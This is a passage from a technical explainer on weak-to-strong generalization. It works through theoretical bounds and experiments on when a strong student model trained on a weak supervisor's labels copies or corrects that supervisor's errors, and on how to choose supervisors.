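$$\frac{1}{\nu}\sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{rep}} + T\,C_{\text{task}}}{n_1 T}} + \sqrt{\frac{C_{\text{task}}}{n_2}}$$

Here C_rep measures the complexity of the representations the learner can choose from, C_task measures the complexity of the functions on top, and ν measures how well the source tasks cover the features. The target labels are again needed only to learn the simple function on top. The square roots make the bound weaker, because halving the error now takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. The result also assumes that the learner can choose the true representation and that all tasks have the same distribution of inputs.

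### Errors that more labels do not remove

In all the linear results above, the label noise is independent of the input. A weak supervisor's errors usually depend on the input, so suppose that the target labels are

$$y = w \cdot B^\top x + b(x) + z$$

where b(x) is the supervisor's systematic error. As the number of labels grows, least squares no longer settles on w. It settles on w + u, where u · Bᵀx is the closest that any weighted sum of the features can come to b(x). The contribution of z still shrinks in proportion to k/n₂, but the error from u stays the same however many labels there are. Whatever part of b(x) is uncorrelated with all the features behaves like noise and averages away.

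The science answers show how much this can matter. Code correct answers as +1 and incorrect ones as −1, and do the same for confident and hesitant answers and for the labeller's verdicts. Assume that half of the answers are correct and half are confident. Truth and tone agree on 800 of the 1,000 answers, so the average of their product is (800 − 200)/1,000 = 0.6. The verdicts match each of them 900 times, which gives an average product of 0.8. If the frozen representation has one feature for correctness and another for confidence, the least-squares weights a and c on the two satisfy

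$$a + 0.6c = 0.8, \qquad 0.6a + c = 0.8$$

Both weights are 0.5. The probe gets the 800 easy answers right, but on the other 200 the features cancel and its output is zero. Breaking those ties at random gives 90% accuracy, the same as the labeller's, so the PGR is 0, and more labels of the same kind would not change it.

Without the confidence feature, the weight on correctness becomes 0.8, its sign is right every time, and the probe scores 100% from the same flawed labels. The labeller's reliance on tone becomes noise because the representation no longer encodes tone. Under weak supervision, a smaller set of features can therefore reduce the number of labels needed and also keep the student from copying some of the labeller's errors.

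Real representations rarely have such a small k. For a probe on Llama 3.1 8B, k is 4,096, so with 2,000 labels the term k/n₂ is about 2, which is too large for the bound to guarantee anything useful. Du and colleagues also analyze representations without a small k, using a penalty or limit on the size of the weights instead. The number of target labels needed then depends on how many directions the source tasks effectively use, not on the length of the vector. If all 10,000 input directions vary equally and the source tasks effectively use 20 of them, pretraining again reduces the number of target labels needed by a factor of about 500.

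Du and colleagues explain this with a simple picture in which pretraining scales up the features that were useful on the source tasks. A large feature needs only a small weight to affect the output, so a limit on the weights favours it. This breaks the tie in the science example. If the confidence feature is larger than the correctness feature, a probe with penalized weights puts more of its effective weight on confidence and follows tone on all 200 conflict cases. Its accuracy falls to 80%. (Analyses based on kernels make a similar point about the supervisor's errors, which the student copies more readily if its representation encodes them strongly.)

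### Pretraining as a good starting point

The bounds above apply when the representation stays fixed in the second stage. Fine-tuning a whole network also changes its features, so the outcome depends on where gradient descent starts and where it moves. Yao and colleagues analyse this case using a student with a single artificial neuron.

They use a single-index model, in which the label depends only on the input's position along one direction:

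$$y = f(v_* \cdot x)$$

The student computes f(w · x) with the same function f, so it only has to turn its weight vector w towards the target v\*. Both vectors have length 1, so their dot product, or correlation, is 1 when they are equal and 0 when they are perpendicular. The weak supervisor is a neuron of the same form whose weight vector points somewhat away from v\*.

Two random directions in d dimensions are almost perpendicular, with a typical correlation of 1/√d, or 0.01 for d = 10,000. The analysis concerns functions with no overall linear or quadratic trend, such as f(z) = z³ − 3z. With ordinary gradient descent on this function, the pull towards the target is proportional to the square of the correlation, so it starts at about a ten-thousandth of its full strength, which is too weak to detect amid the random variation between examples.

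Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that, even with correct labels, a student starting from a random direction makes essentially no progress if it sees each example once and the number of examples is proportional to d. Gradient descent can find the right direction with more examples, about d^(p−1) according to Awano and Suzuki, where p is the order of the lowest trend in f. For z³ − 3z, p is 3, so a student in 10,000 dimensions needs something like 100 million examples.

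In this model, pretraining is principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which unlabelled inputs vary most. The inputs have a variance of 1 in every direction except one, v, where it is larger. If the extra variance is large enough for the amount of unlabelled data, PCA finds a direction close to v. The student starts from that direction or its opposite, whichever fits the weak labels better, so the labels contribute only one bit to the choice of starting point. Everything else depends on how close v is to the target.

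A student that starts close enough is in a region where training on weak labels still moves it the right way. There, the gradient of the loss on weak labels satisfies

$$\nabla L_{\text{weak}}(w) \cdot (w - v_*) \;\ge\; \mu \lVert w - v_* \rVert^2 - \phi \lVert w - v_* \rVert$$

The left side is positive when a small gradient step brings w closer to v\*. On the right, μ measures how strongly the true task pulls the student toward v\*, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient. A small step is guaranteed to bring w closer to v\* as long as the distance between them is greater than φ/μ. At smaller distances, the supervisor's errors can outweigh the pull of the true task.

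This leads to a bound on the student's squared distance from the target after M steps. Leaving out a term that vanishes in high dimensions, and writing r for (1 − δμ/d)^M, it is

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert w_M - v_* \rVert^2 \;\le\; r\,(2 - 2\tau) + (1 - r)\left(\frac{7\delta G}{\mu} + \frac{2\phi^2}{\mu^2}\right)$$

The region contains every w whose correlation with the target is at least τ, so the squared distance from the target at its edge is 2 − 2τ. The step size is δ/d, and G limits the size of the gradients. As training continues, r shrinks and the bound shifts from the first term to the second. Smaller steps reduce 7δG/μ but do not change 2φ²/μ². Here too, the supervisor's systematic error sets a minimum that more labels cannot lower.

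The floor can exceed the supervisor's error. The gradient on weak labels is zero when the student exactly copies the supervisor, so if the supervisor is inside the region, the inequality above implies that its squared distance from the target is at most φ²/μ², which is half of the supervisor's contribution to the floor. The theorem can therefore guarantee an improvement only over a supervisor outside the region, although the student may still outperform one inside it.

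The proof also covers only a small region, with a radius between 0.6° and 6.1° for three example functions, whereas a random start is about 90° from the target. The conditions become stricter as the region shrinks, so a harder task needs both better pretraining and a better supervisor.

In simulations with 200 dimensions and f(z) = z³ − 3z, Yao and colleagues found that the student could beat the supervisor with a much larger angle between v and the target. The supervisor's correlation with the target was 0.5. After 30 training steps, the student beat it if the correlation between v and the target was at least about 0.6, an angle of about 53°. Over 2,000 steps, students that started at 0.7 or 0.9 improved quickly, levelled off and then slowly fell back towards the supervisor's performance. A student that started at 0.1 never beat the supervisor.

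In these successes, the student starts at 0.6, already closer to the target than its supervisor at 0.5. The simulations therefore show that weak labels can improve a student that is already ahead, but they are weaker evidence that a student that starts behind can overtake its supervisor.

Yao and colleagues tested the idea in real language models, using snapshots of Pythia and OLMo. The students were linear classifiers on frozen activations, trained for one pass on labels from Pythia-1B or OLMo-1B. The researchers also trained separate probes on each snapshot to measure how easily a linear classifier could read the concept. For Pythia on the harmlessness data, this measure accounted for about 90% of the variation in weak-to-strong accuracy. It also predicted accuracy better than the model's pretraining loss did, which supports probing a model before fine-tuning it. A strong correlation was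 likely, though, because the probes and the students were both linear classifiers on the same kind of features.

Weak-to-strong generalization can occur without pretraining. Yao and colleagues list several theoretical settings in which a student without pretraining beats its supervisor because of its larger capacity, regularization or early stopping. But they argue that the effect is reliable in language models because of pretraining.

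### Pretraining as a known subspace

Starting the student almost on top of the target assumes a great deal about pretraining. Awano and Suzuki assume less. In their model, the true reward is a sum of several tasks, each depending on its own direction θₖ:

$$r^*(x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} r_k(\theta_k \cdot x)$$

For each task, pretraining gives the student only an s-dimensional subspace that contains the task's direction, where s is much smaller than the full dimension d. The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of neurons for each task. The target task's neurons start in random directions within that task's subspace, so their correlation with the target direction is about 1/√s instead of 1/√d.

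Training repeats three steps:

1. Draw an input from the student's own distribution, which lies almost entirely in the target task's subspace.
2. Ask the supervisor for a score r, clip it to a narrow range around zero, and replace it with r·eʳ.
3. Adjust each neuron's weights slightly to make the student's output agree better with the transformed score, and rescale them to length 1.

The transformation in the second step speeds up learning. For small r, r·eʳ is roughly r + r². The function z⁴ − 6z² + 3 has no linear or quadratic trend, but its square has a quadratic one. The r² term therefore makes the pull towards the target proportional to the correlation instead of its cube, so the correlation grows by a roughly constant percentage at each step, even while it is small.

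Awano and Suzuki prove that a constant fraction of the target task's neurons line up with the target direction after about s^(3/2) steps, ignoring logarithms, with each step using one label from the supervisor. For s = 128 and d = 1,024, that is about 1,450 labels. Ordinary gradient descent from a random start would need on the order of d³, or a billion, examples for the function above. Even if it started inside the right subspace, it would need about d²s, or 134 million, as long as the inputs still varied in all d dimensions. These are growth rates without constants, so only the large differences between them are meaningful.

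The training also leaves the features of other tasks mostly intact. Because nearly all the inputs lie in the target task's subspace, neurons that hardly overlap with it receive only small updates. The proof requires every other task to have more neurons than the target task, a smaller weight in the reward, or both.

Standard fine-tuning does worse in this model, even though its labels are correct apart from random noise. If another task's direction resembles the target's, that task's neurons can start out closer to the target direction than the target's own neurons do. Those neurons then turn towards the target direction first, and the student loses the feature they used to encode. But standard fine-tuning also draws its inputs from all d dimensions and skips the transformation, so the result does not show that weak labels preserve features better than correct labels would on the same inputs.

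Three assumptions carry much of the weight:

- **The supervisor is already aligned with the task.** Every one of its neurons points almost exactly along the target direction, and its errors can be no larger than about 1/√s. The student's guaranteed accuracy is no better than the supervisor's, so the theorem does not establish a positive PGR on the target task. The student surpasses its supervisor in the sense that it learns the task and also keeps abilities that the supervisor lacks.
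- **The inputs are concentrated in the task's subspace.** The share that falls outside must be smaller than about 1/√s, which is 9% for s = 128. These rare inputs cause large jumps and force the training to take smaller steps. This is why the proof needs s^(3/2) steps and not about s.
- **The link function is even.** The link function turns the position along the target direction into a reward, and an even one gives z and −z the same value. A probe for truth does the opposite, since it gives different answers at the two ends of its direction. The proof that other features survive depends on this assumption.

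The only experiment used synthetic data with 1,024 dimensions, a subspace of 128 and two tasks whose directions had a correlation of 0.3. The supervisor had three neurons. After 10,000 steps, the target-task neurons that started with favourable signs and a large enough correlation had reached a correlation of about 0.95 with the target direction. The other task's neurons kept a correlation of about 1.0 with their own direction. Under standard fine-tuning, the target neurons had still not converged after 20 million steps, and the other task's neurons had drifted to a correlation of about 0.8 with the target.

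A student could keep its features for other tasks but still lose the ability to perform those tasks. The analysis covers only the first layer, where the features are. Awano and Suzuki note that refitting the output layer to the supervisor's scores would push the weights on the other tasks' features towards zero, because the scores contain no information about those tasks. They suggest penalizing changes to the output layer as a possible remedy.

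### How closely these models resemble fine-tuning

The shared-representation bounds are the closest match to practice for linear probing, which fits a simple function to frozen features learned in pretraining. Their assumed first stage is less realistic, since language models do not learn from a set of separate regression tasks. But Du and colleagues note that their results carry over to a single task with many classes, if the classes are diverse enough. Next-token prediction is such a task, with one class for each token, although language models train with a different loss.

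Full fine-tuning is harder to fit into this framework. In the 2023 experiments, fine-tuning on correct labels beat probes on the final layer, so letting the features change helped. Both 2026 papers let the features change, but only in networks of one or two layers with mostly Gaussian inputs. Language models have dozens of layers, and their fine-tuning data is text on a limited range of subjects.

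Yao and colleagues exclude functions with a linear trend, and Awano and Suzuki do the same for the target task. A linear probe has such a trend because its output rises steadily along its direction, so the proof that random starts fail does not cover it. The exclusion makes more sense if x is the raw text, since correctness is a complicated function of the words. But then pretraining has to do much more than pick out a direction or a subspace of the inputs.

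None of the three approaches gives usable label counts for a particular language model, because nobody knows the values of δ, μ or s for a real task and the bounds leave out constants that could be large. They can still help separate the effects of random and systematic error, which a learning curve combines. If accuracy is still rising as labels are added, random error is probably part of the problem, and more labels should help. If accuracy has levelled off below the strong ceiling, systematic error in the labels may be the cause. A poor representation could also be the cause, but it would hold the student back even with correct labels, so training the same student on a small set of trusted labels can help tell the two apart.

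The models also leave out the most worrying kind of supervisor, one like the labeller of the science answers, who judges by tone on unfamiliar topics. Yao and colleagues use a neuron pointing the wrong way as the supervisor, and Awano and Suzuki use a nearly perfect one. The PCA model suggests what would happen with such a labeller. PCA picks the direction of greatest variance, whatever that direction represents. If answers vary more in tone than in correctness, the student starts out close to judging whether an answer sounds confident, and labels that match tone 90% of the time do little to change that.

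## Predicting which of the supervisor's errors the student copies

A linear student copies only the systematic errors that its own features can express, so predicting which errors it will copy requires comparing what the student and supervisor can represent. The same comparison helps in choosing a supervisor.

### Disagreement as a measure of the gain

The simplest prediction uses only how much the trained student disagrees with its supervisor on new inputs. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, call this disagreement the misfit. They study a student that keeps its pretrained representation frozen and learns a function on top of it, known as a head. For an input x, let f be the correct label, g the supervisor's label and s the trained student's output. Then

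$$\mathbb{E}(s-f)^2 \;\le\; \mathbb{E}(g-f)^2 - \mathbb{E}(s-g)^2$$

where 𝔼 is the average over new inputs. The student's error is at most the supervisor's error minus the misfit, so the student gains at least as much as it disagrees.

The proof is geometric. Training picks the head whose outputs are closest to the supervisor's. Suppose the available heads form a convex set, meaning any weighted average of two of them is also available, and one of them gives the correct labels. Then the lines from the student to the supervisor and from the student to the truth meet at an angle of at least 90°, so the squared distance from the supervisor to the truth is at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Linear heads form a convex set, and if nothing limits their weights, the angle is exactly 90° and the two quantities are equal, by Pythagoras' theorem.

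In the science example, labels are coded as +1 and −1, so each of the labeller's 100 mistakes has a squared error of 4, and the mean squared error over the 1,000 answers is 0.4. The table compares the two students from the earlier least-squares calculation with a third that has only the confidence feature.

| Student's features | Output | Error | Misfit | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.8 × correctness | 0.04 | 0.36 | 100% |
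| Correctness and confidence | 0.5 × each | 0.20 | 0.20 | 90% |
| Confidence | 0.8 × confidence | 0.68 | 0.36 | 80% |

In the first two rows, the error and the misfit add up to 0.4, as they should. In the third they don't, because no head on the confidence feature gives the correct labels. The first and third students disagree with the labeller by the same amount, but the first is always right and the third is worse than the labeller. Disagreement is therefore evidence of a gain only if the student can represent the correct labels. Even then, the gain may not improve accuracy, since the student in the second row has half the labeller's squared error but the same accuracy.

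Charikar and colleagues also prove a version for students that can only approximate the truth. If the best head has an error of ε and the student trains on n labels, the bound loosens by two terms. One grows with √ε, and the other shrinks with the fourth root of n, so halving it takes 16 times as many labels. For the student with only the confidence feature, ε is 0.64 and √ε is 0.8, twice the labeller's error, so the bound no longer guarantees a gain. In their experiments on synthetic and real data, the gain matched the misfit almost exactly.

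Classifiers usually train with cross-entropy, not squared error. In *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025) extend the inequality to a family of losses that includes both. Convexity is a problem because averaging the output probabilities of two classifiers does not generally give another classifier of the same kind. They get around this by letting the student be a weighted average of k strong models, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

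Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, need neither convexity nor a student that can express the truth. They average over the randomness in training both models, and they give the remaining error term explicitly. For squared error it is

$$2\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(s-f)^2}\;\sqrt{\mathbb{E}(s-\bar g)^2}$$

where ḡ is the average output of all the supervisors that could have led to the same student. The term is small if the student has averaged away the accidents of its own supervisor's training. In an example with ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights), a large enough student does this, while its misfit stays above zero.

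Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that every possible supervisor makes. If chance played no part in the supervisor's training, ḡ would be the supervisor itself. The error term would then vanish only if the student was perfect or copied the supervisor exactly, and a student that copied exactly would have no misfit and no gain.

### Comparing the two representations

The misfit is known only after training, and it doesn't show which errors the student has copied. *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) predicts the copied errors from the supervisor's and student's pretrained representations. In its analysis, both models are linear heads fitted by ridge regression on frozen representations.

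Each representation can be divided into two parts. The principal representation consists of directions that look the same in the training sample as in the whole population, and these tend to be the directions of high variance. What a model learns from these directions carries over to new inputs. In the remaining directions, the vectors of different inputs are either very small or nearly orthogonal to each other. A model can use the remaining directions to memorize its training labels, but they hardly affect its predictions on new inputs.

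The next ingredient is the kernel, a table of similarities between inputs. For n training inputs, K is an n × n matrix whose entry in row i and column j is the dot product of the representations of inputs i and j. The principal kernel uses only the principal representation. From it, Xue and colleagues define

$$P = \tfrac{1}{n}K\left(\tfrac{1}{n}K + (\beta+\gamma)I\right)^{-1}$$

where I is the identity matrix, β is the strength of the ridge penalty and γ is the extra smoothing that comes from the remaining directions. Multiplying a list of n labels by P gives the part of it that the model would reproduce on new data. A pattern of labels along which K/n has eigenvalue λ shrinks by a factor of λ/(λ + β + γ). If β + γ is 0.1, a pattern with λ = 1 keeps 91% of its size and one with λ = 0.01 keeps 9%.

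Let P_w be this matrix for the weak supervisor and P_s the one for the strong student, both computed on the student's training inputs. Let y be the list of correct labels for those inputs.

1. The supervisor trains on other examples with correct labels. Its principal directions look the same in both samples, so its predictions on the student's inputs are approximately P_w y. Its errors are the difference, (I − P_w)y.
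2. The student trains on P_w y. The part that carries over to new data is P_s P_w y.
3. The strong ceiling trains on y itself, and P_s y carries over.
4. The student therefore falls short of its ceiling by P_s y − P_s P_w y, which is P_s(I − P_w)y.

In terms of squared error, the result is

$$\mathbb{E}(\text{ceiling}-\text{student})^2 \;\approx\; \tfrac{1}{n}\,\lVert P_s(I-P_w)\,y\rVert^2$$

and the approximation becomes exact as the samples grow. If the ceiling is nearly perfect, the left side is simply the student's error.

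The factor I − P_w picks out what the supervisor gets wrong because of its representation. P_s then keeps the part of those errors that the student's principal representation can express, and the student copies only errors in that part. The product is therefore small if the supervisor makes few errors or if the student can't express them.

The first step assumes that the supervisor learned from correct labels, so that all its errors come from what its representation lacks. This assumption fails for a person who has the relevant knowledge but labels carelessly, or who has learned a bad rule from someone else.

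### An example with signal strength 0.6

Xue and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a case that can be worked out by hand. The correct labels y are random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The student has one principal feature, which equals y. The supervisor also has one, but it is a mixture,

$$q = \sqrt{0.6}\,y + \sqrt{0.4}\,\zeta$$

where ζ also has mean 0 and variance 1 but has nothing to do with the task. The signal strength of 0.6 is the share of q's variance that comes from y. Both models also have a huge number of tiny random features.

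The best weight for the supervisor to put on q is √0.6, so its predictions and errors are

$$g = 0.6\,y + 0.49\,\zeta, \qquad y - g = 0.4\,y - 0.49\,\zeta$$

The supervisor's average squared error is 0.16 + 0.24 = 0.4. The student fits g using its own feature, y. The first term of g is 0.6 times that feature, and the second is unrelated to it, so the student learns to predict 0.6y. Its error is 0.4y, which gives an average squared error of 0.16. The ceiling's error is close to zero, so the PGR computed from squared error is 0.6.

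So the student copies the supervisor's tendency to understate y but not the error that comes from ζ. If the task were only to say whether y is positive, the supervisor would be right 78% of the time and the student would always be right. Squared error makes the student look worse than it is here, whereas in the science example squared error improved and accuracy did not.

The student fits the weak labels almost perfectly on its training data, so its misfit there is close to zero. There are so many tiny features that each training example has almost its own direction, which the student can use to memorize the example's share of ζ. A new input has almost no component along those directions, so what the student memorized doesn't affect its prediction. Statisticians call this benign overfitting. The misfit therefore has to be measured on new inputs, where it is 0.24, exactly the student's gain.

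For any signal strength η, the supervisor's error is 1 − η and the student's is (1 − η)², the square of the supervisor's. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds the same relationship in a less artificial setting, two-layer networks with random, untrained first layers, where the stronger model is the wider one. For one class of target functions, the student's error scales as the square of the supervisor's, which is the largest improvement that an earlier general bound allows. With other targets or stopping times, the improvement can be smaller or disappear.

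*What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026) analyzes linear regression and finds that the student filters out much of the supervisor's noise, but also learns to ignore any part of the task that the supervisor's features don't cover, even if it could have learned that part from correct labels. More weak labels don't help, because none of them contain the missing information.

### Predicting the outcome without labels

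The formula P_s(I − P_w)y requires the correct labels. To avoid needing them, Xue and colleagues use the operator norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any list of labels. It measures the worst case over all possible tasks and depends only on the two models and a set of unlabelled inputs. Its square times the average squared label is an upper limit on the squared gap between student and ceiling. In the example above, that limit is 0.4, while the actual squared gap is 0.16. A second version, ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖, gives exactly 0.16 there, though the two versions performed about equally well on real models.

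They tested the measure in three settings. In each, they kept one student and varied the supervisor.

| Tasks | Student | Supervisors | Trained part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three sets of molecular properties | MolBERT | 150 small transformers | Linear head |
| Two sets of moral judgements | NV-Embed-v2 | 22 text-embedding models | Linear head |
| Science questions, product reviews, reading comprehension | Qwen-7B | 28 smaller language models | Whole model |

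The 150 molecular models came in three widths, each pretrained for between 1 and 50 passes over the same data. The team trained a student on each supervisor's labels and compared the students' test errors with the measure using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. The correlations were high on all eight datasets, so supervisors with a lower value of the measure generally produced better students.

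Size predicted the student's error less well than the measure did. Some molecular supervisors of width 64 produced better students than some of width 128, probably because they had more pretraining. Among the smaller language models, the student's error was only weakly related to the length of the activation vector but still correlated with the measure.

Full fine-tuning changes the representation, so the third setting needed several heuristics. The team used the pretrained model's activations from all layers, normalized layer by layer, because the last layer alone gave worse results. They approximated the principal representation by keeping the coordinates whose variance was above a chosen fraction of the largest variance, because principal component analysis, which they used in the other two settings, would have required too much computation. They used a single number for each model to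 represent all sources of regularization, including early stopping.

For the language models, Xue and colleagues tried 98 combinations of these settings on each dataset and reported the best one. Someone without correct labels couldn't identify that combination, because doing so requires knowing the students' true errors. For such a user, the worst combination is more relevant, and its correlation was still about 0.6 on all three datasets. For the text-embedding models, some settings gave lower correlations.

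The tests also show only that the measure can rank supervisors for a given student, not that it can predict the student's accuracy or rank students for a given supervisor. The measure might partly reflect which supervisors are better at everything, so it would be useful to compare it with each supervisor's accuracy on a small set of trusted labels.

### Supervisors with different features

A supervisor with an adequate representation can still make errors because its own training labels were few or noisy. Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) analyse this case in *Discrepancies are Virtue*. They assume that the supervisor and the student can both represent the task almost perfectly, so most of the supervisor's error comes from chance in its training.

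Suppose the supervisor trains on n labels with noise variance σ², and its relevant features span a space of d_w dimensions. The student's features span d_s dimensions, and it trains on N weak labels. The overlap between the two spaces, c, is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them. It is 0 if they are perpendicular and reaches its maximum, the smaller of the two dimensions, if one contains the other. For normally distributed features, the variance of each model's predictions is

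$$\text{supervisor: } \frac{\sigma^2 d_w}{n-d_w-1} \qquad\quad \text{student: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n-d_w-1}\left(c + \frac{d_s}{N}(d_w - c)\right)$$

The student inherits all the variance in the c shared dimensions, however many weak labels it gets. In the rest of the supervisor's dimensions, the errors act like independent noise, and their effect on the student shrinks as N grows. Dong and colleagues simulated a supervisor with 200 dimensions and a student with 100, for which the formula gives the student the following share of the supervisor's variance.

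| Overlap | 1,000 weak labels | 10,000 weak labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 dimensions | 14.5% | 6.0% |
| 90 dimensions | 50.5% | 45.6% |

Suppose a supervisor recognizes the make of a car by the shape of its body, while the student looks at the logo. The supervisor's mistakes about shapes have little to do with logos, so the student can average them out.

This result is about different errors from the measure from Xue and colleagues, which is why the two seem to conflict. That measure is lowest when the supervisor's representation covers everything in the student's. Covering more of the student's representation will help if the supervisor lacks something the task needs, while differences between the models' features will help if it lacks nothing and its errors come from a small or noisy training set. The two results also measure success differently, since a better supervisor can lead to a better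 student that recovers a smaller share of the gap. In simulations where noise no longer dominated, the student sometimes failed to beat its supervisor.

The evidence from real models is mixed. Dong and colleagues trained a CLIP image model to estimate people's ages from photographs, using labels from five ResNet networks, and found a higher PGR when the estimated overlap was a smaller fraction of the supervisor's dimensions. But the student's and supervisors' feature vectors have different lengths, so the team matched them with a random matrix before measuring the overlap, which removes any real alignment between the features. All five reported overlaps are within 0.3 of d_s × d_w divided by the shorter vector length, the average the random matrix would give for any two sets of features. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of whether the features actually differed.

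A second test, which doesn't depend on estimating the overlap, added random noise to the supervisor's training labels. This raised PGR on the age task, a digit task and a film review sentiment task, which supports the idea that students are good at removing errors that come from chance. Dong and colleagues also cite extensive experiments by Goel and colleagues, in which students gained less from supervisors that were more similar to them.

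When the supervisor has some correct labels to train on, the student could train on those labels directly instead. In the simulations with an overlap of 90, this worked better than training the student on the supervisor's predictions. With an overlap of 10, training on the supervisor's predictions worked better, as long as the supervisor's training set was not too large.

### Errors that are easy or hard to imitate

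Burns and colleagues measured copying in language models by student–supervisor agreement, the share of test inputs on which the two give the same answer. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Agreement on correct answers can't exceed that accuracy, so in those cases the student must have repeated some of the supervisor's mistakes.

Larger students agreed with the supervisor's mistakes less often than smaller students, even though they had more capacity to copy them. The confidence loss lowered agreement further, mainly on inputs where the supervisor was wrong. As in reward modelling, students also picked up errors late in training. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the correct labels peaked would have raised PGR by about 15 percentage points compared with training to the end, but this requires those labels.

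To test whether the kind of error matters, the team ran a controlled experiment with linear probes. They took a GPT-4-family model's representations of science questions and trained supervisors on only the first k numbers of each vector. These supervisors labelled 13,000 examples for a student that used the whole vector. The student could reproduce everything its supervisor did, and its accuracy was barely higher.

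The team then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped a random selection of them to keep the accuracy the same. This time the student was much more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student recovered roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, because it removed the random errors but kept the ones it could imitate.

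Both analyses of the representations predict this pattern. If the supervisor's features are a subset of the student's, the overlap is complete and the student can express every one of the supervisor's errors. Random flips are unrelated to the student's features.

Fully fine-tuned models behaved similarly. Burns and colleagues made several sets of labels with the same accuracy but different kinds of errors, for instance by flipping the labels of the longest questions or of those on which the strong ceiling was least confident. PGR varied widely between these sets. Students began copying the errors on long questions much sooner than they copied a weak model's natural errors, presumably because length is easy to detect. With random flips, accuracy often kept improving throughout training.

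One experiment added a sentence to every prompt stating the supervisor's verdict. The student could then imitate the supervisor just by reading the prompt, and the average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, or from around 0.8 to 0.046 with the confidence loss. The experiment represents the extreme case of the worry that future models will imitate people well.

### Choosing a supervisor

A supervisor's accuracy is therefore an unreliable guide to how accurate its student will be. Suppose one supervisor has a squared error of 4, of which 3.9 lies in patterns the student can't express, and another has a squared error of 1, all of it in patterns the student can express. If the student's features can represent the truth, the student's error is 0.1 with the first supervisor and 1 with the second.

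Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, analyze this choice for students whose outputs depend linearly on their training labels, such as ridge regression on a frozen representation. In one example, the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The only difference is whether the largest errors fall outside what the student can represent. The usual methods of combining labels, such as weighting labellers by accuracy or agreement, can therefore give the most weight to the wrong labellers.

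They also prove that no amount of unlabelled data can settle the choice. Let u, z and v be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1. The supervisor's labels are 2u + z + v, and the student can express u and z but not v, so it learns 2u + z. If the correct label is u/2 + v, the supervisor's error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25, so the student does worse than its supervisor. If the correct label is −u/2 − v, the supervisor's error is 11.25 and the student's is 8.25, so the student does better. The inputs, the weak labels and the trained student are the same in both cases.

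The label-free measure from Xue and colleagues avoids this problem by assuming that the supervisor learned from correct labels by a known method. That assumption is reasonable for a small model that someone has just fine-tuned. But nobody knows the rule that turned the truth into human labellers' labels, and unlabelled data can't verify a guess about it.

A modest number of trusted labels is enough to choose a good weighting. Li and Cai prove that with m supervisors and n trusted labels coded as +1 and −1, it is possible to find a weighting whose expected squared error is at most (m − 1)/n above that of the best possible weighting. For five supervisors and 400 labels, that is 0.01. The bound doesn't depend on the length of the student's representation, because the labels are used only to weight a few students that are already trained.

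Charikar and colleagues suggest a related rule, which is to train one student per supervisor and keep the student with the smallest difference between its supervisor's error and the misfit. This rule also needs some trusted labels to estimate each supervisor's error. Scoring the students directly on those labels is simpler and doesn't depend on whether the students can represent the truth.

It is unknown how often the most accurate supervisor is the wrong choice in practice. Li and Cai's experiments are all synthetic. In one of them, the rank correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors were spread evenly over all directions and 0.34 when they were concentrated in some. Their guarantee also requires each trained student to be a linear function of its labels, so that training on a mixture of two supervisors' labels gives the same result as mixing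 the two students trained separately. This doesn't hold under full fine-tuning, where each mixture needs its own training run.

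## Predicting which concept wins when several fit the labels

If a student's features can express both the wanted concept and a rival, the student can fit the labels with either or a mixture. The outcome depends largely on each concept's predictivity and salience. Predictivity is how well a concept predicts the labels, and it depends only on the data. Salience is how readily training picks up the concept from a given pretrained model. In the science answers, correctness and confidence are equally predictive, so the outcome depends on their salience.

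### An illustration with two features

An invented example shows how the two quantities combine when variance is the measure of salience. As in the earlier example with signal strength 0.6, the supervisor's labels are

$$g = 0.6\,y + 0.49\,z$$

where y is the correct label and z an unrelated source of error, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The student had no feature for z before. This time it has two features, √λ_y · y and √λ_z · z, with variances λ_y and λ_z. Ridge regression with a penalty of 1 chooses the weights a and b that minimize

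$$\mathbb{E}\big(g - a\sqrt{\lambda_y}\,y - b\sqrt{\lambda_z}\,z\big)^2 + a^2 + b^2$$

Because y and z are uncorrelated, this splits into a separate problem for each feature:

$$\Big[(0.6 - a\sqrt{\lambda_y})^2 + a^2\Big] + \Big[(0.49 - b\sqrt{\lambda_z})^2 + b^2\Big]$$

Setting the derivative with respect to a to zero gives a = 0.6√λ_y / (λ_y + 1). Multiplying by the feature √λ_y · y gives its contribution to the output. The same steps work for z, so the student learns

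$$s = 0.6\,\frac{\lambda_y}{\lambda_y+1}\,y \;+\; 0.49\,\frac{\lambda_z}{\lambda_z+1}\,z$$

Each coefficient is the product of a number from the labels (0.6 or 0.49) and a shrinkage factor from the representation.

| Variance of y feature | Variance of z feature | Shrinkage factors | Student learns | Accuracy on the sign of y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1/9 | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.54y + 0.05z | 97% |
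| 1/9 | 9 | 0.1 and 0.9 | 0.06y + 0.44z | 54% |

The accuracies assume that y and z are normally distributed. As before, the supervisor gets the sign right 78% of the time and the ceiling is 100%, so the same labels give a PGR of about 0.87 with the first representation and −1.1 with the second.

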